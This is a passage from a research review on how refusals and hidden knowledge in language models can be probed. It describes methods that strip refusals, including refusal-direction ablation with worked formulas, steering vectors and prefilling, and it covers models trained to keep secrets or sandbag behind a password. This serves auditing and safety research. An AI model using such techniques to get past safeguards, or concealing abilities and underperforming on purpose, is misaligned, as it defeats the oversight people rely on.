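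The pattern was similar when requests included extra text designed to defeat refusals. Si and colleagues tested two kinds of this text on the three smaller models, and DoLa lowered its success rate in 10 of 12 comparisons, by one to seven percentage points. Both exceptions involved Llama 2, where one kind of text succeeded 1% of the time with ordinary decoding and 2.5% or 4.5% with DoLa.

DoLa did not make the models more cautious in general. On harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the lower-half version reduced refusals from 9% to 5% for Mistral and from 40% to 34% for Llama 2.

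Si and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so these tests measure only whether a model refuses. There appears to be no published test of whether layer contrast makes harmful answers more accurate. That could matter for a model that already complies, since DoLa is designed to improve factual accuracy. The size of any effect would depend on how well the method works on ordinary facts, where later results are much weaker than the original ones.

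### Later tests of the method

Si and colleagues found that DoLa barely changed scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. They suggest that their results may differ from the original ones because Chuang and colleagues' prompts included worked examples before each question, which Si and colleagues left out.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a more basic problem in *PruneCD*: the early layer often has no useful predictions to contrast with. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 1,000 trivia questions and measured the entropy of each layer's predictions, which is higher when probability is spread more widely. The full model's entropy averaged 1.37, while the early layer's averaged 11.75, almost the maximum for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. On average, the two layers shared fewer than one of their top 25 tokens.

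If the early layer gives every word the same probability, layer contrast divides all of the last layer's probabilities by the same number. This leaves their ranking unchanged, so a refusal that ranked first would still rank first.

Even so, DoLa lowered the truthfulness of the model's written answers to TruthfulQA from 89% to 79% and raised their informativeness from 42% to 66%. Small irregularities in the early layer may have contributed, or the repetition penalty may have discouraged non-answers. The 33-billion-parameter LLaMA had also become more informative and less truthful with DoLa.

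In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chat models' confident errors. They tested 24 configurations of layer contrast on 200 confident wrong answers and 200 confident right ones, to see whether any corrected the errors without spoiling the right answers. Among the configurations that kept at least 97% of the right answers, the best had a net gain of two to four answers. The worst configuration overall, on a Qwen model, kept only 1% of the right answers.

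Huang and colleagues separately compared DoLa with repeated ordinary decoding, the control, on four chat models. The table shows the number of errors each method removed minus the number of correct answers it made wrong.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +21 | +34 |
| Qwen3 8B | +3 | −83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17 | +14 |
| Tülu 3 8B | −3 | +2 |

DoLa did better than the control on two models, slightly worse on one and far worse on the fourth. The gains may not reflect recovered facts, because an error also counted as removed if the model hedged or declined to answer.

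Huang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the size of the wrong answer's lead. Before softmax, the wrong word typically leads by at least 3.8 points, and nearly all of that lead appears in the last 15% of the layers. The early layer scores the candidate answers almost equally, so subtracting a fraction of its scores changes the gap by only about 0.3 to 0.6 points, and the wrong word stays ahead. A refusal with a similar late lead would stay ahead for the same reason, although Huang and colleagues did not examine refusals.

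When a model was confidently wrong, the right answer often ranked well below the wrong one. The median rank of the right answer's first token was 5 or 6 for well-known facts, and for obscure facts it was 16 in the Qwen model and 42 in Mistral. Specialised harmful knowledge may well be more like the obscure facts. If so, changing the decoding would be unlikely to bring it out, even from a model that did not refuse.

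### Contrasting with something other than an early layer

Several successors to DoLa replace the early layer with a better comparison. In *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues noticed that early layers favour English words even when the model is writing in another language, so the contrast partly measures a change of language. DoLa also did poorly on their English reasoning tests, changing average accuracy by between −6.5 and +1.3 points across five models compared with ordinary decoding. Their method instead compares the full model with a version that skips some lower layers but still runs the upper ones, and it raised average accuracy on every model.

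Yu and colleagues do something similar, removing the layers whose loss most damages performance on a truthfulness test. On average, the reduced model shares 15.5 of its top 25 words with the full one. When decoding contrasted the two models, Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TruthfulQA were 93% truthful and 85% informative, both higher than with ordinary decoding or DoLa. Other successors keep the early layers but choose or combine them differently. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the model's attention to choose the layer. *ALW* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports better reasoning from a contrast that adapts to noise in the shallow layers.

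The effect of these successors on refusals is harder to predict, because the reduced model might also refuse. The contrast should strengthen the refusal if the reduced model refuses less firmly than the full model, as in the example above, and weaken it if the reduced model refuses more firmly. Li and Harris found that skipping later layers made a Llama model more compliant, which suggests that the first case could occur for some choices of layers.

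Some researchers deliberately use contrasts to control refusals or harmful output. *DSCD* (2025) adapts DoLa to make output less toxic by reducing the influence of the parts of the model it identifies as toxic. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) describes methods that estimate which words a refusal would use. Some raise the probability of those words to improve safety, and others lower it so that the model stops refusing harmless requests. The paper argues that applying either adjustment to every request cannot both reduce needless refusals and keep the model safe.

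## Removing the refusal direction and adding steering vectors

Layer contrast changes how words are chosen but not the model's activations. Refusal-direction ablation and activation steering do alter the activations, and they can change a model's refusal rate far more than DoLa did. For both methods, researchers first estimate a direction in activation space from two sets of examples.

### Directions, addition and deletion

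Suppose a researcher runs a model on many requests that it refuses and many that it answers, and averages the activations within each group. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = average over refused requests − average over answered requests

If a made-up model had two-entry vectors and these averages were (4, 6) and (1, 2), then r would be (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing r by its length gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

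The dot product x · r̂ measures how far an activation x extends along the refusal direction r̂. It averages 7.2 for refused requests and 2.2 for answered ones, so a later layer could use it to tell the two groups apart.

Steering adds a multiple of the vector to an activation:

x′ = x + αr

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the activation the opposite way. For example, if a harmless request produces the activation (2, 1), its component along the direction is 2. Adding r once gives (5, 5), with a component of 7. The activation now resembles those of refused requests, so the model may refuse.

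Ablation subtracts whatever component the activation already has:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

For the activation (5, 0), the component along the direction is 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8), or (1.8, 2.4), leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose component is zero. Ablation makes this component zero for every request, so later layers can no longer use the direction to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In a real model with 4,096 entries per vector, ablation leaves the 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to the direction unchanged.

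Researchers build steering vectors for other traits in the same way, for instance from flattering and blunt answers. They compare two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors after scaling both to length one. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

### A single direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues founded this line of work with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which tested 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Deleting one direction from a model's activations reduced refusals, and a classifier marked many of the resulting outputs as unsafe. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models began to refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of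 yoga, a Gemma model replied that the information could be dangerous.

Deletion shows that these models depend on the direction to refuse, and adding it is enough to produce a refusal. The effect of deletion varied between models. On another set of 159 harmful requests, three Qwen models with the direction deleted gave harmful answers 78% to 84% of the time, compared with 4% to 23% for three Llama 2 models. The Llama 2 models came with written safety instructions that helped them keep refusing.

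Deleting the refusal direction barely changed general ability. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on tests of knowledge, science and maths moved by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Only TruthfulQA scores fell consistently, by 1 to 3.5 points in these models. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because the test includes misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss. These scores are no evidence that deleting the direction gave the models access to better information.

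The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of the intervention. The researchers acknowledge that the direction might really represent something like "harm" or "danger".

### More than one direction

Later work found that deleting one direction is often not enough to remove refusal. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, reports that it largely suppressed refusal in the smaller Qwen 3 reasoning models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. In the largest, with 14 billion, most refusals remained even after several directions were deleted. Size can't be the whole explanation, since deleting one direction suppressed refusal of most requests in the older Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. Differences in training probably matter too.

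Winninger also deleted random directions as a control. Removing up to ten of them made no difference in the two larger models. In the smallest, the rate of harmful answers rose from 22% to 45%, so some of the apparent success of ablation in small models may come from disturbing the model in general rather than from removing the refusal direction.

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eleven categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that are harmful, are missing information, or ask for things the model cannot do. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were close to perpendicular.

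Despite these differences, steering along any of the eleven directions had much the same effect: refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The effects differed mainly in the style of refusal, such as a statement of policy or a request for clarification.

Removing the safety direction was more selective. It nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Safety refusals and these other refusals therefore depend on partly separate directions.

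Models' recognition of harm is also separate from refusal. Zhao and colleagues had shown this for activations at the end of a prompt, and *HARC* extends the result to the answer. The researchers deleted the refusal direction to obtain harmful answers, then compared activations during those answers with activations during harmless ones. The resulting direction indicated harm while a model was writing a harmful answer, even when disguised wording had kept the request from registering as harmful. The pattern held in five model families. As with probes, the direction could partly reflect the vocabulary of harmful text.

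The harmfulness and refusal directions are not completely separate, though. In Llama 3.1 8B, they were closely aligned at some depths and nearly perpendicular at others, so deleting the refusal direction may also remove part of the model's representation of harm.

### Where the harmful content comes from

Ablating the refusal direction removes the model's tendency to refuse, but it does not extract hidden content. The direction is a single vector, identical for every request, and it contains no facts about chemistry, computer security or any other subject. Deleting this component only removes information from the activations. If the model then answers a harmful question, it generates the answer from its weights, token by token, as it would for any other question.

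This explanation requires the facts to survive safety training, and there is some direct evidence that facts do. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant and usually include safety training. They gave each model pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They then copied activations from the true statement into the model's processing of the false one to see where this made the model more likely to answer "TRUE".

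The points that mattered were almost the same before and after post-training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps of these points for the two versions had a correlation of at least 0.98 on each of seven datasets. Copying activations from the original model into the post-trained one almost always worked. Copying them in the other direction often failed, which suggests that post-training adds new representations of facts while keeping the old ones usable. But the refusal direction differed between the two versions. Du and colleagues tested simple facts about cities, numbers and translations, so we can only infer that their result applies to hazardous knowledge.

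Many harmful requests need no stored facts, as the persona-steering examples showed. Another example, from Arditi and colleagues, is a request for a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. With the refusal direction removed, Llama 3 8B wrote about unnamed "insiders" and a long-standing addiction. The model had no hidden knowledge of such an addiction, so the intervention only made it comply by inventing the details.

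The difference between reading an answer from the model's internals and making the model write it matters more for auditing than for misuse. An auditor who deletes the refusal direction gets only the model's written answer, which may be mistaken or made up. There is also no refusal to delete when a model hides something by giving a false answer.

### How good are the answers?

If ablation only restores willingness, a model's harmful answers should be about as good as its answers to harmless questions of similar difficulty. The stable scores on general tests fit this prediction, as do the results of *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that measures the side effects of five steering methods on three models. Suppressing refusal changed nearly everything else the benchmark measured, but not performance on expert-level science questions.

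With refusal suppressed, the models also agreed with users more uncritically and did more to prolong conversations. Moral judgement and resistance to toxic statements got much worse in Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed in Qwen 2.5 7B. The recovered content therefore comes from a somewhat altered model. Uncritical agreement could make harmful answers in particular less accurate, if the model goes along with a user's mistaken plan.

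Direct evidence about harmful answers is much weaker, because most studies rely on a classifier or another language model to judge whether an output looks harmful. Winninger calls measurement the main problem with the work and asks how to grade a model that explains how to make a bomb but gives soap as the main ingredient. Winninger counted an answer as harmful only if the model agreed to the request and supplied harmful information, but found that rewording the judge's instructions could change the score.

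In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) scored coherence as well as harm. They built their vectors from a model retrained to write insecure code, and these vectors made other models give coherent harmful answers to unrelated requests. As the steering got stronger, the text began to break down and the share of coherent harmful answers fell. But a coherent answer can still be wrong, and the scores again came from language models.

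None of these tests compares harmful answers with an expert answer key. The evidence is consistent with ablation giving access to a model's ordinary ability, but it does not establish how accurate the model's answers are on dangerous subjects.

### Steering towards unrelated traits

Developers might use steering to make a model friendlier or better at following instructions, so several groups have examined whether this accidentally weakens refusals. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built vectors from multiple-choice questions by comparing a model's activations when the chosen answer expressed a trait and when it did not. They picked traits with no explicit link to refusal, such as openness, sycophancy and a willingness to coordinate with other AI systems.

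In the largest highlighted example, steering Qwen2.5 14B towards "self-awareness" raised its compliance with 100 harmful requests from 4% to 42%. This increase was exceptional, as most shifts were under 15 percentage points without extra text designed to defeat refusals. With such text, shifts ranged from a 50-point decrease to a 57-point increase.

It was hard to guess from the trait whether steering would make the models more or less compliant. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made them more compliant, which seems natural. Steering towards coordination with other AIs or opposition to LGBTQ rights made them less compliant. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, while the self-awareness vector made them refuse fewer. These vectors seem to have changed how readily the models answered requests in general, whether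 harmful or harmless.

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the overlap between each vector and the refusal direction. On requests with added text, where the effect was clearest, the correlation between a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on harmful compliance was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. Vectors that pointed against refusal made these models more compliant. The smallest model showed no such relationship.

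To test whether the overlap caused the effect, the researchers deleted the refusal component from each steering vector before adding it. The average change in harmful compliance shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. So the refusal direction is only part of the cause. Vectors that oppose it probably also oppose other directions involved in refusal, which would explain why the overlap predicts the effect so well but accounts for so little of it. Li and colleagues add that later layers may rebuild the deleted component.

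### Random vectors and everyday concepts

Even a random vector can weaken refusals. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) added random vectors to the activations of models that otherwise refused all 100 test requests. Harmful compliance rose to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and request. Across 1,000 random vectors and all 100 requests, the average was 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. The steering was mild enough that Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell by less than one point.

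The researchers then tried vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a separate model that breaks activations down into many directions, most of which match a recognisable concept. Vectors for everyday concepts did about as much damage as random ones, again averaging 4.6% for Llama. One that made the model write in Portuguese also made it comply with a harmful request. Another, for "brand identity", made the model write a scam email after stating that it would not really write one.

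Given 100 attempts each, 817 of 1,000 concept vectors defeated at least one refusal. With that many attempts, even a low success rate can produce a high count. If every attempt had an independent 4.6% chance of success, about 99% of the vectors would have succeeded at least once. The best vector worked on 35 requests, and success on one category of harm did little to predict success on another. Developers would therefore find it hard to identify dangerous vectors by testing them on a few requests.

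These results seem to conflict with the audit by Li and colleagues, because the harmful concept vectors had almost no overlap with the refusal direction. Random vectors would have almost none either, since the cosine similarity between a random direction and a fixed one in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.016. The most likely explanation is that a vector can weaken a refusal in more than one way. It can push directly against the refusal direction, or it can disturb the earlier computation that would have produced the refusal. The coffee-preference vector in *Who's asking?*, which raised the response rate by six points, may have disturbed that earlier computation.

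The difference in the size of the interventions helps reconcile Korznikov and colleagues' results with Winninger's finding that deleting random directions had no effect on larger models. Deleting a random direction from an activation of length 100 typically removes a component of length less than 2. Korznikov and colleagues made a much larger change by adding vectors whose length was a large fraction of the activation's own.

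### Useful steering and its side effects

Steering vectors with legitimate uses have similar effects. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built one vector to reduce needless refusals and another to make models produce output in JSON, a structured data format. They used only harmless examples, and both vectors worked as intended. The first cut Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%. But steering also increased compliance with harmful requests in the three models tested.

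Xiong and colleagues attribute this to steering's effect on the first few words of the answer, which become less likely to begin a refusal and shape the text that follows. This would explain how even a formatting vector can reduce refusals, since output that has to start with a bracket can't start with a refusal such as "Sorry".

Steering can also protect refusals. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) studied a method that adds a trait's vector while a model is being retrained and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. Retraining three models on examples of made-up information alone left them complying with 61% to 91% of harmful requests. When a hallucination vector was added during retraining, the resulting models complied with only 4% to 22%.

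Much of this benefit probably came from preventing damage that the retraining would otherwise have done. With sycophancy data and a sycophancy vector, the changes were small, and some safety tests showed improvement while others showed decline. Each result comes from a single training run.

The damage to safety may be avoidable. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that the part of a steering vector that weakens safety contributes little to its intended effect. The researchers find and remove that part while limiting any increase in needless refusals. If this works widely, the damage comes from how researchers build the vectors rather than from steering itself.

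### Vectors for honesty

Honesty vectors are especially relevant because an auditor might use one to make a model reveal what it knows. The closest evidence in these audits is about truthfulness, or getting the facts right, which is different from honesty. An honest model reports what it represents as true, even if that is mistaken.

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) trained a small addition to Llama 3 8B on wrong answers to TruthfulQA to get a direction for hallucination. They then steered the model in the opposite direction and measured its accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions and its compliance with two sets of harmful requests.

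| Steering away from hallucination | TruthfulQA accuracy | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Harmful compliance, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Mild | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Moderate | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| Strong | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Mild steering barely changed accuracy or harmful compliance, while strong steering nearly doubled accuracy and removed most refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this joint rise to an overlap between the attention components that contribute to hallucinations and those that contribute to refusals. Given the results with random vectors, some of the rise under strong steering may also come from general disturbance to the model.

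An example in the paper shows why a more compliant model may not be more honest. The safety-trained model refuses to answer a loaded question about race and crime. The "truthful" response cites FBI statistics for six groups, but four of the six rates end in 444.6 or 444.9, which suggests that the model invented them.

Other results don't show a fixed link between truthfulness and compliance. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the models that hallucinated less also refused more. Siu and colleagues found that successful steering against hallucination usually had few side effects, although one such intervention partly removed Llama 3.1 8B's refusals. Du and colleagues found that post-training changes the refusal direction but leaves the truthfulness direction largely unchanged, which suggests that a vector could target one without the other.

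An honesty vector may therefore weaken refusals, as vectors for Portuguese and JSON do, but the evidence does not show that honesty vectors are especially dangerous. A direct test would require a model that withholds facts an experimenter can check, such as a planted secret or a politically censored event.

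## Models trained to keep a known secret or hide a known skill

Experimenters who plant a secret in a model know the right answer in advance, so they can score a technique by how often it finds that answer. Because the secret is harmless, they can also publish it in full. Some researchers have trained models to conceal a single fact, and others have trained them to hide a skill such as programming. The two kinds of experiment have produced quite different results.

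### Three secrets

Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of secret-keeping model:

- *Secret word*: Google's Gemma 2 9B plays a guessing game, giving hints about a word such as "gold" without ever saying it. It learned from 300 conversations that never contained the word, so it had to infer the word from the hints.
- *User's gender*: Another version of Gemma 2 9B gives advice suited to a woman, or in a second version to a man, but replies that it can't tell when the user asks. It learned from 500 examples whose answers all suited a user of one gender.
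- *Encoded instruction*: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B receives an ordinary question together with an instruction in Base64, a standard way of rewriting text as a string of characters. It follows the instruction, for example by answering in the style of a telegram, but does not reveal it. It learned from about 43,000 examples.

The first two models store the secret in their weights, while the third receives it in the prompt. Additional training examples taught all three to refuse direct questions about the secret. To check that the models used what they had learned, the researchers tested them on tasks that require the secret. The trained models scored about as well as the original models did when the prompt stated it.

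### The auditor and the control

A smaller language model acted as the auditor, to imitate people overseeing a system more capable than their tools. It saw one exchange with the secret-keeping model, and the researchers told it what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. GPT-4 rated how close each guess at the instruction was in meaning to the real one, and the best rating counted. The researchers then gave the auditor extra information from one technique at a time and measured how much its guesses improved.

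Some of this information came from the logit lens and some from sparse autoencoders, which also supplied the vectors for everyday concepts in the steering experiments. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild an activation out of a long list of "features", using only a few at a time:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the activation, b is a constant, each dᵢ is the fixed direction for feature i, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature in x. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and the use of many features. A language model can then write a short description of each feature, such as "references to gold in various contexts", based on the texts that activate it most.

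Many active features concern punctuation or the format of a chat, so Cywiński and colleagues ranked them with a formula that favours rare ones:

score = average strength × log(1 / share of tokens on which the feature is active)

Suppose two features are equally strong, but one is active on one token in 1,000 and the other on half of all tokens. The natural logarithms of their inverse frequencies are 6.9 and 0.7, so the rare feature scores about ten times as high. The auditor received either descriptions of the top features or the words closest to their directions.

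As a control, the researchers took the same readouts from the original model, which had never learned the secret. If the readouts helped only by repeating ideas already in the conversation, the original model's should have helped too.

The secrets were detectable in the trained models' activations. When the prompts asked for hints, the auditor guessed the secret word 42% of the time from the conversation alone and 84% with the logit lens, but only 19% with the logit lens applied to the original model. When the secret was the user's gender, feature descriptions raised the auditor's accuracy from 52%, about chance, to 85%, while descriptions from the original model gave 50%.

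### Asking for the secret directly

A second test used prompts designed to make the models state their secrets. The table gives the auditor's success rate, or its similarity score for the encoded instruction, as a percentage. "Word similarity" is a variant of the logit lens that compares activations directly with the vectors the model uses to represent words.

| Information given to the auditor | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
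|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Word similarity | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Autoencoder, descriptions | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| Autoencoder, words | 3 | 42 | 61 |
| Reply begun for the model | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| User's message begun for the model | 7 | 97 | 98 |

The internal methods helped fairly consistently, although the logit lens lowered the score for the encoded instruction in the first test from 24% to 19%. The best method was different for each secret, so an auditor who didn't already know the secret would not know which method's output to trust.

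Two methods that use only text did far better on the instruction and the gender. In one, called prefilling, the model continues a reply that the researcher has begun. In the other, the model continues a message from the user. Secrecy training mostly teaches the model how to begin its reply to a question about the secret. When the researcher has already written that beginning, the most probable continuation may be the secret. This agrees with earlier evidence that the first few words of a reply largely determine whether a model refuses.

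These rates partly reflect tuning. The researchers tried ten openings for the gender model on separate examples whose answers they knew, and success ranged from 45% to 88% depending on the wording. An auditor who didn't know the secret could not choose the best wording this way.

Prefilling failed to elicit the secret word because the model, which rarely refused, often named a wrong word, such as "secret". It named the right one much more often when the researchers also asked for the word in another language. They suggest that training suppressed one particular English token but left the concept available.

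### Refusing without using the secret

The logit lens helped the auditor find the secret word 84% of the time when the model was giving hints, but only 4% of the time when it was asked directly for the word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, because it only has to recognise that someone is asking for the word. To give a hint about gold, it has to compute something about gold, and the readout then contains "gold" in several languages.

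The other two models showed no such drop, probably because of where the researchers read the activations. For the gender model, they read them at words such as "I" and "my" in the user's message, where they expected the model to represent the user. For the encoded instruction, they read them at the instruction itself, which the model appears to decode as it processes the prompt. In both cases, the information can be present before the model starts to refuse.

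Most harmful requests probably resemble the secret word in this respect. A model can recognise that a request concerns a weapon and refuse without working out any part of the answer. A readout would then contain the topic and signs of danger but no instructions, even if the model could write good ones under other conditions.

Better ways of reading a model's internals can recover somewhat more. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. On the same kinds of secret, it found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method, and scored 59% rather than 52% on the encoded instruction. It did better than prefilling on the secret word but still far worse on the instruction.

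### A correction to the internal methods

In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues reported stronger results for the internal methods, which beat prefilling on the secret word. They later found that they had trained the secret-word and gender models on too narrow a set of examples. The models had learned activation patterns biased towards their secrets, which made the internal methods "unrealistically effective" on the secret word.

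*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes the underlying problem, which is that training a model on examples about one subject can shift its activations towards that subject even while it processes the first few tokens of unrelated text. A readout may then detect the training rather than anything the model is currently using. To correct for this, Cywiński and colleagues retrained the two models with ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material, and the results above come from the retrained models.

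### Skills behind a password

Researchers study hidden skills by training a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method. It distinguishes between exhibiting a capability, which means giving good answers to typical prompts, and possessing it, which means giving good answers to at least one reasonable prompt. A prompt that supplies the capability doesn't count, so a model that translates French only when the prompt includes a dictionary does not possess the ability to translate.

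In their coding test, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote good code when given the password and otherwise imitated the poor code of a much smaller model. The researchers tried to recover the skill without the password, mainly by fine-tuning (further training on a set of examples). For tasks with long answers, such as coding, a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. One solution can't teach a model to program, so the skill must already have been in the weights. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also used one correct demonstration to restore full performance in models trained to underperform.

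Recovering performance on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained on solutions from a weaker model, they recovered only part of the hidden performance. Evaluators who rely on fine-tuning may therefore underestimate a dangerous skill if nobody can provide expert examples.

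In *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study, researchers locked two abilities behind a password: answering multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and writing programs. They made the lock harder to break in some models by adding circuit-breaking, which trains the internal activations, as well as the output, to differ when the password is missing. Prompting recovered the multiple-choice answers from both kinds of model, but activation steering did not. Only fine-tuning recovered the programming skill from the circuit-broken models. The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators can do it, and combinations of prompting techniques when they can't.

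In a later test, fine-tuning did not always work best. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, applied several methods to base and chat-trained versions of the same two kinds of locked model. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, where guessing among the four options would score 25%.

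| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small addition | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Both text-based methods clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning on the password-locked models. Fine-tuning results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across repeated runs on one model. Much of this is probably because Niyigaba and colleagues used only four examples in their main experiments, far fewer than Greenblatt and colleagues needed for multiple-choice questions.

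The last row shows that some internal interventions can work where steering failed. Niyigaba and colleagues looked for attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block, whose activity became less coordinated with related heads when a model underperformed. They then trained a small adjustment to those heads. But to find the heads in a locked model, they had to compare its ordinary behaviour with its behaviour after prefilling. Just switching the heads off while prefilling or prompting with worked examples added at most about one percentage point on these models, so reading the internals contributed little beyond what the text-based methods recovered.

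### Which is the better model for a dangerous capability?

A single activation can represent a secret word, a readout can list it, and researchers can check the auditor's answer by comparing it with the word. But a model writes a program one token at a time, with each token depending on the code so far, so no single activation contains the finished program. Researchers can only find out whether a model can program by getting it to write code and testing the result.

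Most dangerous capabilities resemble a hidden skill more than a one-word secret. Someone planning a cyberattack needs working code and help debugging it, and would get little use from a list of related words. A one-word secret is a reasonable stand-in only when a person already has the skills and lacks one particular fact.

Multiple-choice questions about weapons fall in between. The correct answer is one of the options, so a high score shows that the model can recognise it but not that the model could produce it or carry out the steps around it. In *The Elicitation Game*, prompting recovered multiple-choice answers from the circuit-broken models but not their programming skill. Multiple-choice scores may therefore overstate how much a technique would help someone who wanted to cause harm.

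Even a locked skill differs from a safety-trained refusal. A locked model gives a poor answer that looks like lack of ability, whereas a model that refuses is openly declining. Refusal training also doesn't usually teach a model to imitate a weaker one. Steering failed against password locks but worked against refusals. These results don't contradict each other, since the two kinds of training may work differently inside the model.

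### The objection that planted secrets are artificial

Training a model briefly on one secret is very different from the long process that shapes a commercial model. The correction by Cywiński and colleagues showed that such brief, narrow training can make readouts look better than they are, and later studies suggest that mixing unrelated chat into the training data does not fully solve the problem.

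Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to plant the same harmless habits in small models, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. The models in each group showed their habit about equally often, but the readouts' success varied widely with the training method. Activation oracles identified the habit 41% of the time on average in models trained directly, and 16% in models that had learned it by imitating another trained model's answers. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data lowered the oracles' accuracy substantially in two of eight comparisons, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. Cywiński and colleagues used a much higher proportion of unrelated data, but these mixed results give little assurance that this removed the bias. Sparse autoencoders, the best internal method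 for the gender secret, produced little valid signal in Szablewski and colleagues' models.

Artificial training can also make a readout look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a behaviour often damages a model's general abilities. Across 19 models from the *Lottery* collection, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). According to Wang and colleagues' survey of earlier work, Cywiński and colleagues did not report whether their secret-keeping models had kept their general knowledge or conversational quality.

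Cywiński and colleagues accept much of the objection, acknowledging that a secret from ordinary training may be spread more widely through a model's activations and so be harder to find. Their control with the original model shows that the readouts detect something the secret-keeping training added, but it does not show that a secret from ordinary training would look the same.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of the objection by training very small models with a password lock from the start. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that were locked later, but still only a small number. The team also warns that a real hidden skill may be less prominent in the model than one that researchers deliberately strengthened before locking it.

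The exact success rates are therefore weak evidence about commercial models. Comparing methods on the same model is more informative but can also be unreliable, because the correction reversed the ranking of prefilling and the internal methods on the secret word. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies models that already conceal facts because of censorship, so it doesn't need to plant secrets.

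## Political censorship in Chinese open-weight models

Several Chinese developers have trained their open-weight models to withhold or misstate facts about politics and history, yet the models sometimes give those facts correctly. These models are a more natural test of elicitation than models in which researchers plant secrets or passwords, because the concealment comes from the developers' own training.

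*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the censorship to Chinese law, including the 2017 Cybersecurity Law and content rules from 2020. Companies comply by training their models to censor and by filtering their online services. A downloaded model runs without the company's filter, so any remaining censorship comes from its weights.

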